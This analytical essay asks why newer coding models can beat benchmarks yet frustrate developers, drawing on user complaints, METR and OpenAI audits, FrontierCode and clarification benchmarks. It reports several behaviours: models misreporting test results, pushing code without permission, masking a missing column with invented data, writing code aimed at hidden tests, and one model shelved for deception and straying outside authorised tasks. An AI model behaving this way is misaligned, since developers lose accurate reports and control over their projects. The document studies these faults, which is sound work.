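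## Newer models that score higher and please some developers less

Rising standards and harder tasks can make an unchanged model look worse, but developers also complain about new models. A new model can solve more problems than the one it replaces and still be worse at something a particular developer relied on. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, the last from a more powerful and more expensive line. Each release earned higher scores or good reviews, but also drew complaints from people who preferred an earlier model.

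### Complaints about four Claude releases

Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April and beat Opus 4.6 on several key benchmarks, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). In its launch announcement, Anthropic warned that the new model takes instructions more literally, so prompts written for older models can have unexpected results. For example, a project's rules might say "add a test for every change". An older model may have skipped the test when correcting a spelling mistake in a comment, so the developer never noticed that the rule was too broad. A more literal model writes the test, and the developer wonders why it is doing so much unnecessary work.

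Testers at Every, a publication that reviews new models, disagreed about Opus 4.7. Its chief executive, Dan Shipper, wrote that the model "breaks a lot of existing prompts", while another tester called it "a real step up in depth and capabilities". Other early users complained that its answers were too long and that it ignored their instructions, the opposite of what Anthropic described. Early judgments of the model in Claude Code also reflect word limits that were in place for its first four days, until Anthropic removed them on 20 April.

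The announcement also says that Opus 4.7 thinks more at high effort and that the same text can take up to 35% more tokens. The model still did better on token use in Anthropic's own coding evaluation, but there it works alone from a single prompt, and Anthropic cautions that the results may not represent interactive coding. A developer who sends forty messages in an afternoon could therefore use up her allowance sooner, even if the published chart is accurate.

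Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May. It scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 4.8 With Gains in Coding and Honesty* (2026). Anthropic also reported that it was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. Yet one of the year's most specific complaints concerns this kind of honesty. A Hacker News user called ghoul2, quoted in The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026), described a decline that seemed to have begun with Opus 4.8. The model would run the test suite, search the output for "PASS" and miss the four tests that had failed, and it kept doing this despite instructions not to.

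In a suite of 200 tests, that search would return the 196 passing results and omit the four failing ones. Anthropic's figure and ghoul2's account can both be right. The figure is a relative change averaged over Anthropic's own test cases, so it would fit a fall from 40% to 10% as well as one from 4% to 1%. It also concerns flaws in code the model wrote, and a model could get better at noticing those while picking up a bad way of reading test output.

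Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July. According to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5*, it more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench, one of the tests Anthropic used for the launch. Willison (2026) noted that early reactions were positive and that the model ranked first on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm. Anthropic had called the model "thoughtful and proactive", and Willison guessed from an anecdote in the announcement that it might be "relentlessly proactive".

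Three weeks later, Mun logadan (2026), in *Why does Opus 5 feel worse to work with?*, complained about much the same trait. The developer accepted that Opus 5 was more capable than Opus 4.7 and 4.8 but called it a downgrade to work with, and colleagues agreed. Opus 5 needed "careful babysitting", the developer wrote, while the earlier models asked questions when the intent was unclear, checked their assumptions and left the developer's plans alone.

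A Hacker News user called jorl17 made a harsher version of this complaint about Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. In comments quoted by The AI Downside, jorl17 said the model acted without permission "All. The. Time." and pushed finished work to the shared copy of the project without being told to. It also answered two yes-or-no questions with five paragraphs that dealt with only one of them. jorl17 allowed that it might have been a bad day, but had seen the same behavior across several projects and machines and planned to go back to Fable 5. *Vibe Check* (Parrott and Shipper, 2026) found Fable 5.1 more powerful than Fable 5, easier to use and able to work on coding challenges for days at a time. A model that works for days has to make many decisions without asking, so the praise and the complaint may be about the same trait.

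### Wordiness, and complaints about OpenAI's models

Users complained about wordiness in other companies' models as well as Anthropic's. The AI Downside's *'It Answers in Poetry Now'* (2026) collected Reddit posts from one week in August in which users of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all said that the models buried short answers under paragraphs of jargon. A fault at one company can't explain complaints about all three. The companies may have trained their models in similar ways, or readers may have grown tired of a style they once found impressive. Anyone can check whether a model has become wordier by sending the same prompts to two versions and counting the words.

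In *有没有感觉 Codex 越来越比不上 Claude 了*, posted in October, Wenwener (2026) asked users of the Chinese forum V2EX whether they felt Codex was falling further behind Claude. One person, who had just lost access to Claude, said OpenAI's models seemed slow at first and then stupid. Another said GPT models had always been long-winded and repetitive, and had always added useless fallback code. Others disagreed. One thought OpenAI's Astra model was good at back-end work and reasoning, and another saw little difference between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol at medium effort, as long as the design document was good enough.

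Most of these people were comparing Codex with a rival rather than with last month's Codex. One wrote that since Opus 5.5 came out, the gap had become so obvious that Codex was basically unusable. If Chen and colleagues are right that using better models raises people's standards, a strong release from Anthropic could lead people to complain that OpenAI's product has got worse even if it hasn't changed.

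None of these posts shows how common a problem is. The V2EX thread had 54 replies from about 7,100 views. The AI Downside exists to document the disadvantages of AI, and its article warns that complaint threads in launch week over-represent annoyed people. The article also quotes users who called Fable "extraordinarily useful" and "the most powerful programming model". Some of the posts are still useful because they describe a fault precisely enough for someone else to look for it.

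### Do developers go back to older models?

Usage figures would be better evidence of how many developers prefer an older model, since they can usually keep using it for a while, but the public figures mostly don't measure this. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to about 400 models, publishes the number of tokens each one processes. Selland (2026) reports in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* that about 80% of the volume goes to models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% to models that cost $5 or more. We can learn a lot about price from these figures but very little about loyalty to old versions, because many of the cheap models are new.

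In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* ranked a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labelled 1017 first, with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, and the version without that label second, with 13 trillion. If 1017 means 17 October, about six-sevenths of the two versions' combined traffic had moved to the newer one within two months. Opus 5.5 was the highest-ranked Claude model, in fourth place.

Press reports don't settle the question either. *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* (Cawley, 2026) reports that old models quickly fall out of use, while The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* reports that developers are losing interest in the newest ones. Both could be true if developers are moving to cheaper new models.

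Opus 5 offers a cleaner comparison because Anthropic charged the same for it as for Opus 4.8. A developer who tried Opus 5 for a week and then returned to Opus 4.8 did not do so for a lower price per token. Anthropic could count these developers, leaving out automated systems that nobody had updated. If 2% went back, Mun logadan's experience would be unusual, but if 20% did, the benchmarks would have missed a serious problem.

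### Twiss's missing column

In January 2026, before any of these four releases, Jamie Twiss tested a related suspicion, that the main models had stopped improving during 2025 and then begun to get worse. He described it in *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse*, a guest article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Twiss runs Carrington Labs, which makes credit-risk models for lenders, and he sometimes went back to older coding models. According to hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026), he worried that obvious failures, such as crashes, were giving way to code that runs without errors but is subtly wrong.

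Twiss wrote a short Python program that loads a table and adds 1 to each value in a column called "index_value". The table has no such column, so the program stops with a missing-column error. He sent the error to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary, although no code can restore the missing data. He counted an answer as helpful if it pointed to the missing column or helped him find the problem, as useless if it only repeated what he had sent, and as counterproductive if it hid the problem, for example by inventing data.

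In three of ten trials, GPT-4 explained that the column was probably missing, although Twiss had asked for code only. In six, it added a check that would report the missing column, and in one it repeated his code. Twiss describes all ten answers as useful, but by his own definitions the answer that repeated his code was useless. GPT-4.1 arguably did better. In nine of ten trials, its code printed the names of the existing columns, with a comment suggesting that he check them.

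GPT-5 replaced the missing column with the row number in all ten trials. The program then ran without an error and filled the new column with 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the missing column was supposed to hold a price index, for example, a lender's risk model would then use those row numbers as prices. Twiss repeated the test on Claude models and reported a similar trend, but gave no counts.

A difference of ten out of ten versus none out of ten is very unlikely to be chance, so GPT-5 did behave differently from GPT-4 on this prompt. But all 90 trials used the same prompt, so they can't show how often GPT-5 hides a problem in other code.

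The prompt is also unusual in ways that may matter. "Index_value" sounds like the row index, so GPT-5's guess was less absurd than it would have been for a column called "income". The models couldn't open the data file, though an agent in Claude Code or Codex normally can. Twiss had also forbidden commentary, so GPT-4 disobeyed him in three of its best answers. In the GPT-4 dispute of 2023, by contrast, people complained because a newer version added extra text when told to return only code. But GPT-5 could have obeyed the ban and still pointed out the problem inside the code, as GPT-4.1 did.

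### Why a pass rate misses these faults

SWE-bench and its descendants could not have detected the difference Twiss found. Their tasks come from problems that somebody has already solved, so every task is supposed to have a solution. The answer "this can't be fixed in the code" gets no points, even though it would be right for a request like Twiss's, whereas an attempted fix sometimes passes by luck.

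The score also doesn't account for what the model reports about its work. Suppose one model solves 80 tasks out of 100 and reports failure on 15 of the other 20. Its successor solves 85 but reports success on all 100. The successor scores five points higher, but a developer who relies on its reports ends up with 15 hidden faults instead of five. She would probably prefer the older model, and she would be right if hidden faults do her much more harm than unfinished work.

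Unrequested work usually doesn't lower a model's benchmark score either, as long as the tests still pass. A model that rewrites two neighbouring functions gets the same score as one that changes a single line. Benchmark tasks also have no shared project that a model could wrongly push code to, and no colleagues who would be annoyed.

### METR's study of what maintainers would merge

METR measured part of this gap in March 2026 by asking four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches written by models. The maintainers came from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Judging by the published counts, 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests and 31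 had failed them.

The maintainer either accepted each patch or requested changes. A maintainer who requested changes had to give a main reason, which could be that the patch did not solve the problem, broke other code, or had poor code quality. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than a real one would be.

Maintainers are not consistent, so a rejection may reflect the reviewer as much as the patch. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate was 50%, meaning its patches were accepted half as often as the human ones.

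After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score, compared with 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that, even allowing for their inconsistency, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

The correction is based on only 47 human patches, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty this adds. With so few patches, the true acceptance rate for human patches could be from about 55% to 81%. A rough calculation from METR's counts puts the gap between 18 and 30 points over that range, so the main result holds. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human patches, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted figures for the models too low.

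The models also had only one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. METR cautions that its results don't show a basic limit on what the models can do, and says better prompting might fix many of the problems. A patch that passes the tests often still needs a round of corrections.

This explains why scores overstate usefulness, but not why a newer model would please people less than an older one. In METR's data, maintainers also accepted newer models' work more often. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but METR calls the evidence for this difference weak. The difference shrinks to 4 points, with a very large margin of error, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release. On the scikit-learn project, acceptance rose faster than the score.

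Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of patches that passed the tests rose only from 60 to 63, and most of the improvement was in code quality. A benchmark would have made the first upgrade look huge and the second trivial, though a maintainer might well have valued the second more than the scores suggested.

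### OpenAI's reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified

Faults in the tasks can also make a higher score mean less than it seems. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and asked other companies to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

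They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one task was to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description doesn't mention. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things missing from the description. One description covers a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

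About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that wrote correct code for every task but could not guess the hidden requirements would therefore score around 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left for meaningful improvement.

Models can still pass flawed tasks if they have seen the answers. The projects are public, and their code and release notes end up in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. GPT-5.2 may not have memorized the answers to all of them, but memorizing that small number would be enough to look like six months of progress.

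OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. Each model reproduced the original fix or the wording of the description for some tasks. This shows that the models can recall the material when pressed, but not that they use it in an ordinary run. OpenAI had a commercial reason to dislike the benchmark because, as METR notes, Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But OpenAI found the problem in its own model first and published the evidence, so the motive doesn't weaken the findings much.

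OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it had problems too, and Dan and colleagues later repaired 119 of its tasks. Models also rank differently across newer benchmarks. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks with short prompts and longer solutions, GPT-5.5 solved 70% and Opus 4.8 solved 58%, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. The same article reports results from ProgramBench, which tests whether models can recreate 200 existing programs. Opus 4.7 came close on 3% of them and Opus 4.6 on 2.5%, a difference of one program.

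### How FrontierCode grades code

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, launched FrontierCode in June 2026 to measure what METR's maintainers were judging. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 open-source projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the model has to work out the rest from the project and its guidelines.

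A patch first has to meet every requirement that the maintainer considers essential, which Lu and colleagues call blockers. If it fails one, it scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many of the less important criteria it meets, such as style and readability. The checks go well beyond hidden tests:

- Limits on which files the patch may touch and how many lines it may change catch work that goes beyond the request.
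- Tests written by the model have to fail on the original code. A test that passes before the fix proves nothing about the fix.
- Where many solutions are valid, a language model adapts the reference tests to the names the patch uses, so that a correct solution doesn't fail as it did with get_annotation.
- A language model compares the patch with written criteria for code quality.

One task asks for a function, LOG_WARNING, that prints every warning in a C++ program. Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and then printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line will go there. The patch would have passed conventional tests, but it scored zero because the maintainer had made this a blocker.

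At launch, Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7%. Lu and colleagues also give scores for the hardest 100 tasks and for all 150. From those it is possible to work out roughly how a model did on the easier ones, if the same effort setting was best throughout:

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 (best open model) |
|---|---|---|
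| 50 easiest | about 87% | about 79% |
| 50 in the middle | about 55% | about 28% |
| 50 hardest | 13.4% | 3.8% |

A developer with mostly easy work would see little difference between these two models, but one with moderately hard work would find Opus 4.8 about twice as good. The score of 13.4% sounds worse than it is, because those 50 tasks are the hardest in the set.

Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro, though they describe these errors as false positives in one place and as all misclassifications in another. The tasks are private, which helps keep them out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking the grading. FrontierCode also has no score for human-written patches. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted, so another maintainer might not have treated the LOG_WARNING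 fault as a blocker. Each FrontierCode score partly measures how well a model matches one maintainer's taste. That is a drawback in a general ranking, though a developer wants to know something similar about her own project.

### Does training to pass checks cause the trouble?

Mun logadan suspects that the complaints and the scores have the same cause, but labels this idea "baseless speculation". A good benchmark task is self-contained and has an answer, so selecting models by their scores, or training them on similar tasks with automatic checks, rewards bold guesses. If 20 of 100 training tasks are ambiguous and a guess is right 70% of the time, a model that guesses passes 14 of the 20, while one that stops to ask passes none because nobody is there to answer. Training would then push the model towards guessing, and developers would get that habit along with the higher score.

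Twiss suspects that companies instead train their assistants on whether users accept the code, and that inexperienced users accept anything that runs, though he says he is guessing. If he is right, better tests would not help much, because the misleading signal comes from users.

Some evidence supports the first idea. One SWE-bench Verified task needs a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had such a parameter, decided to add it, and wrote "Hidden tests will check new behavior". It was writing code to pass hidden tests as well as to fix the reported issue. This is a single example, which OpenAI chose to illustrate contamination, but it is hard to explain unless the model has learned that hidden tests matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extra patches that passed the tests without solving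 the problem also support this idea.

Other evidence shows that training for higher scores doesn't have to make models worse at serving the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, which hidden tests don't reward. Opus 4.8, which ghoul2 said had missed failed tests, led FrontierCode, a benchmark that penalises bad tests and changes outside the scope of the task. Companies can presumably reward more than test scores in training, and to some extent they already do.

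The behaviour may also be partly deliberate. Anthropic advertised Opus 5 as proactive, and many customers want an agent that works overnight without stopping. A model trained for them will annoy someone who wants to approve each step, even if nothing went wrong in training. Anthropic now advertises that Opus 5.5 "stays in scope" and reports clearly on what it did. This suggests that the company heard the complaints and thinks it can train a model to behave this way, though marketing copy doesn't show that it has succeeded.

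Comparing one release with the next can't separate these causes, because the training data, the size of the model and the system prompt may all change at once. A company could separate them by training two copies of the same model on the same tasks, rewarding one only for passing the tests and the other also for staying within the request and reporting failures honestly. If only the first copy began to push code without permission or hide missing columns, Mun logadan's explanation would look much stronger.

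Companies can measure some of these faults before a release. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. ghoul2 and jorl17 had described similar faults in Claude a few weeks earlier, although OpenAI's tests may have involved much more serious behaviour than an unwanted push or an overlooked test failure.

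## Whether a model asks when the request is unclear

One of Mun logadan's complaints about Opus 5 was that, unlike earlier models, it didn't ask when the intent was unclear. A benchmark like SWE-bench can't test this, because nobody is there to answer questions and only the final patch counts. The people who screened SWE-bench Verified also removed issues they found too vague, including many of the tasks where a question would have helped. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, point out that an agent that happens to guess a missing requirement correctly gets the same score as one that would have asked.

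*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "Output the square of A + B" as an example of an unclear request. It could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. If A is 2 and B is 3, one program prints 25 and the other prints 7. Each program is correct for its reading, but the hidden tests accept only one.

Unclear requests at work are usually harder to spot. In an example from *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a developer asks Claude Code to "Add Brotli decoding support" to Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. Brotli is a compression format, and the library sends each web server a list of the formats it can read. Claude Code could have added only Brotli to that list, but it made the library list every format that a lower-level package, urllib3, can decode, including one called zstd. It also left the minimum version of urllib3 at 1.21.1, although Brotli needs 1.25, so a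 user with version 1.24 would read about Brotli support in the documentation but not have it. Claude Code mentioned neither choice in its final reply. Some developers would have wanted it to ask about them, while others would have found the question a waste of time.

### Two asking rates

The number of questions a model asks is a poor measure of its judgment, since a model that always asks will catch every vague request. Measuring judgment requires both the share of vague tasks on which the model asks and the share of complete tasks on which it asks unnecessarily.

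Suppose two models each attempt 100 vague tasks and 100 complete ones. With no user to answer questions, each solves 80 of the complete tasks and, by guessing, 30 of the vague ones, so both have a pass rate of 55%. Now suppose a user can answer questions, and an answer raises the chance of solving a vague task from 30% to 80%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved with nobody to answer | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
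| Asks when needed | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Asks when not needed | 5 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Vague tasks solved with a user | 65 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| All tasks solved with a user | 145 of 200 | 115 of 200 |

A developer who switches from model A to model B will complain that the model no longer asks when a request is unclear, and also that it keeps asking about things she has already told it. Both complaints are true of model B, and the ordinary pass rate reflects neither.

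### Vague versions of SWE-bench issues

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured both rates. They had GPT-4o shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified to vague summaries, which usually left out the code snippets and error messages. GPT-4o also played the user, answering only from the full issue and otherwise replying that it didn't have the information.

In one experiment, the instructions required models to ask questions about unclear requests. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved 89% as many issues as it did when given the full text of each issue. The figure was about 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. A short conversation can therefore recover much of the performance lost to a vague request, at least for the better models.

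Another experiment tested whether models would choose to ask questions. Each model received either the full issue or the vague one, with one of three instructions. The neutral instruction said the model could ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one told it to check that it had all the necessary information before going on, and the strong one said that asking was critical to success.

| Instruction | Sonnet 3.5, when needed | Sonnet 3.5, when not needed | Sonnet 4, when needed | Sonnet 4, when not needed |
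|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 19% | 0% | 56% | 8% |
| Moderate | 91% | 24% | 58% | 10% |
| Strong | 90% | 36% | 82% | 3% |

Whether the newer model asks more or less depends on the instruction. With the neutral instruction, upgrading from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4 would have nearly tripled how often the model asked when it needed to. With the moderate instruction, the upgrade would have cut that rate from 91% to 58%, and a developer could fairly have said that the model now often failed to ask. Part of that drop may come from how Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted, since they looked only at the first three turns and the Sonnet models tend to explore the code before they ask.

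The other models did worse. When strongly encouraged to ask, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on 94% of the vague issues and 93% of the complete ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Qwen 3 Coder scores about as well as Sonnet 4 on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, but it never asked a question under any of the three instructions.

### Tests of newer models

Some vague requests don't need a question. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to delete one or two pieces of information from tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and let agents question a simulated user who knew what was missing. In trial runs, agents could reliably work out the missing information themselves in 35 of the 100 resulting tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. With the user's help, the number of tasks GPT-5.2 solved in at least one of three attempts rose from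 69 to 91. Sonnet 4.5 solved 79 with or without the user. It guessed better than GPT-5.2, but would probably have solved more tasks if it had asked more often.

Trinh and colleagues had annotators build three to five information gaps into each of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. An agent notices many of these gaps only after it has started work. To make guessing almost useless, the annotators kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69% of the tasks with full information and 9% when it had to ask for what was missing. It found 35% of the gaps, and only 26% of its questions were about a gap. GPT-5.4 found fewer gaps, 27%, but 52% of its questions were about one.

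The fall from 69% to 9% exaggerates the problem because an agent has to find every gap to pass. An agent with a 35% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four only 1.5% of the time. The share of gaps found is a fairer measure, and it is still low. Many of the complaints in spring 2026 were about Opus 4.6. A model that misses two gaps in three and asks mostly about other things could well have annoyed both users who wanted more questions and users who wanted fewer. However, this test did not run Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

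More recent models do well if someone tells them to ask. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from paid jobs on the freelance site Upwork. They gave nine models incomplete requests and told them to clarify the requirements with a simulated client before writing code. GPT-6 Astra then delivered working software for 67% of the jobs, Opus 5 for 63% and Fable 5.1 for 60%. These scores are too close to rank the three models. Li and colleagues also ran tests without a client, but only on two smaller models. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, succeeded on 6% of the jobs without a client, 49% with one and 75% with the complete requirements.

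So Opus 5 can find out what a client wants, but it may not do so in ordinary use. Narayanan and Kapoor drew this distinction between capability and behaviour in the GPT-4 dispute. A little evidence comes from Fang and colleagues, who gave Opus 5 in Claude Code 40 requests for small changes to Python projects, half of them vague, and asked it to explain each change briefly. Its replies described 70 decisions but said what the request had left open for only three of them (4%). Adding a plugin that reviews the changes for such decisions raised the share to 60%. The test did not count the questions Opus 5 asked, and asking for brief explanations makes omissions more likely. Still, the result fits Mun logadan's complaint that the developer has to find the assumptions herself.

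### Needless requests for permission

A model that asks "Should I continue?" is seeking consent, which doesn't clarify the task. Vanik treated phrases like this in his logs as a sign of decline, but other users want to approve each step. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested whether agents adapt to such preferences, though its agents operated a computer, which is a different job from coding. The agents asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review first, mostly for confirmation, and in 16% of cases where the user had told them to act. They mostly followed the user's wishes, but sometimes failed to ask when they should have and sometimes asked when they shouldn't have.

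The models' questions about the task itself often missed what was unclear. Of 609 questions, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 24% concerned something the user had left out. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked questions in 23% of cases, Opus 5.5 in 12%, and no other model in more than 5%.

Agents also fail to ask for permission when it would matter. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed rules from 48 tasks, such as which data the agent was allowed to use. The agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, about as many as with complete instructions, and broke a removed rule in every task they finished. They hadn't seen these rules, but they could have asked before opening a protected file and seldom did.

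Requests for permission therefore need a separate count. If a model asks before it pushes code to a shared project, the question would count as needless under the second asking rate whenever the task description was complete. But jorl17, who complained that Fable 5.1 pushed work without permission, would have welcomed that question.

### How far simulated users resemble developers

Researchers simulate users mainly because human participants are expensive. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) describes a test with ten human participants and then a method for simulating their answers so that others could repeat the experiment cheaply. Almost all the results above depend on simulated users. AM-Bench is an exception, because nobody answered the agents.

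A simulated user has the complete requirements and replies at once, however many questions the model has already asked. A real developer may not have decided what she wants, or may be too busy to reply. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real ones. They also found that real vague issues contain more code, error messages and links than their summaries do, so a real issue can look complete when it isn't.

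Some simulated users are less helpful than real people would be. The one in HiL-Bench replies "irrelevant question" to anything that isn't on the annotators' list, even if the question is sensible. A colleague who heard a slightly misdirected question would often guess what the model needed to know. The figure of 26% for Opus 4.6 may therefore be too low. The client in SWE-Clar is probably more realistic, because its requirements come from real conversations and another model checks its replies. But it is only available before coding starts, whereas the real clients revealed some requirements much later.

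Simulated users also can't show how questions affect the person who answers them. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), 180 people read model answers, some of which contained an error. They reported the error in 30% of the faulty answers when the model had first asked clarifying questions, and in 38% when it hadn't. They also agreed with the faulty passage more often when the model had asked questions. The difference is modest, and the answers were not code. If the same happens with code, a developer whose new model asks fewer questions would catch more of its mistakes, and might conclude that it makes more of them.

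Simulated users are good enough to show that missing information matters and that some models are much better than others at asking for it. They are little help in estimating how many questions a developer will tolerate. The two asking rates depend less on the simulated users than the success rates do, because a model asks its first question before the user has answered anything.

### What could change how often a model asks

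Prompts also have a large measured effect outside Ambig-SWE. Pu and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 300 times on tool-use tasks with a note about the user added to the system prompt. The model asked 266 questions when the note said that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when it said that the user was very busy and that only a risk of factual failure justified an interruption. The answers raised the average share of each task completed by 26 percentage points in the first case and 17 in the second.

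The rest of the harness also affects how often a model asks questions. Fang and colleagues gave 80 complete programming problems to the same small Qwen model in two harnesses. It asked a needless question on 5% of them in Claude Code and on 32.5% in OpenHands. When questions were needed, it asked few of them in either harness (6% and 8%). In AM-Bench, agents given unclear instructions asked questions in 27% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 9% to 11% in the other three, including Codex. A developer could notice a change of this size after an automatic update to the harness, even if the model stayed the same.

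Training can also change whether a model asks for clarification. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a gap in the request and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The trained model found more gaps, wasted fewer questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions in software projects, so it had apparently learned something more general than a list of things to ask about. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models asked good questions at more than twice the rate of baseline models.

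These experiments all trained models to get better at asking. Mun logadan suspects that training on automatically checked tasks makes them worse at it, and training for long unsupervised work might too, but no vendor has published a test of either. The effect of word limits like the one Anthropic put in Claude Code's system prompt in April is also unknown. A model limited to 25 words between tool calls may skip the question or ask a shorter one.

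The effect of effort on how often a model asks is harder to judge. Anthropic says that higher effort lets Claude take more steps before it checks back with the user, which suggests fewer interruptions, but it gives no figures for questions. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking turned on and off. It asked slightly fewer questions with thinking on (0.24 per task) than off (0.29), and the tasks needed 1.65 on average. This comparison covered one model on short programming puzzles, and turning thinking on is not the same as moving from medium to high effort.

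None of the coding studies shows a steady decline from one version to the next. The drop from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4 appeared clearly under one instruction and reversed under another. On HiL-Bench's software tasks, GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the gaps than GPT-5.3-Codex (27% versus 23.5%), but a smaller share of its questions was on target (52% versus 56.5%). Both differences are small enough to be chance.

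The studies also don't compare Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the same coding tasks, which is the comparison needed to check Mun logadan's complaint. A small experiment could do this by running all three models in one release of Claude Code, with its normal system prompt, on 100 vague and 100 complete tasks, and stopping each run at the first question. If one model asked a question on 50 of the vague tasks and its successor on 30, the difference would be about three times what chance usually produces.

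## Consistency over long and repeated tasks

A model that asks the right questions can still do a task well one day and fail at a similar one two days later. The usual pass rate can't show this, because it counts how many tasks succeed without checking whether the same ones would succeed again. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that SWE-bench and its variants give each issue a single attempt. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many studies report only a first-attempt pass rate, too often from one run.

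### Two ways to score 70%

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. A steady model solves the same 70 every time and never solves the other 30, while an erratic model has a 70% chance of solving each of the 100. Both have a pass rate of 70%, but a developer soon learns which jobs not to give the steady model. The erratic model may fail at any job, including one it did perfectly yesterday.

Repeated attempts separate the two. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

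pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and the benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate in one run | 70% | 70% |
| pass@5 | 70% | 99.8% |
| pass^5 | 70% | 16.8% |

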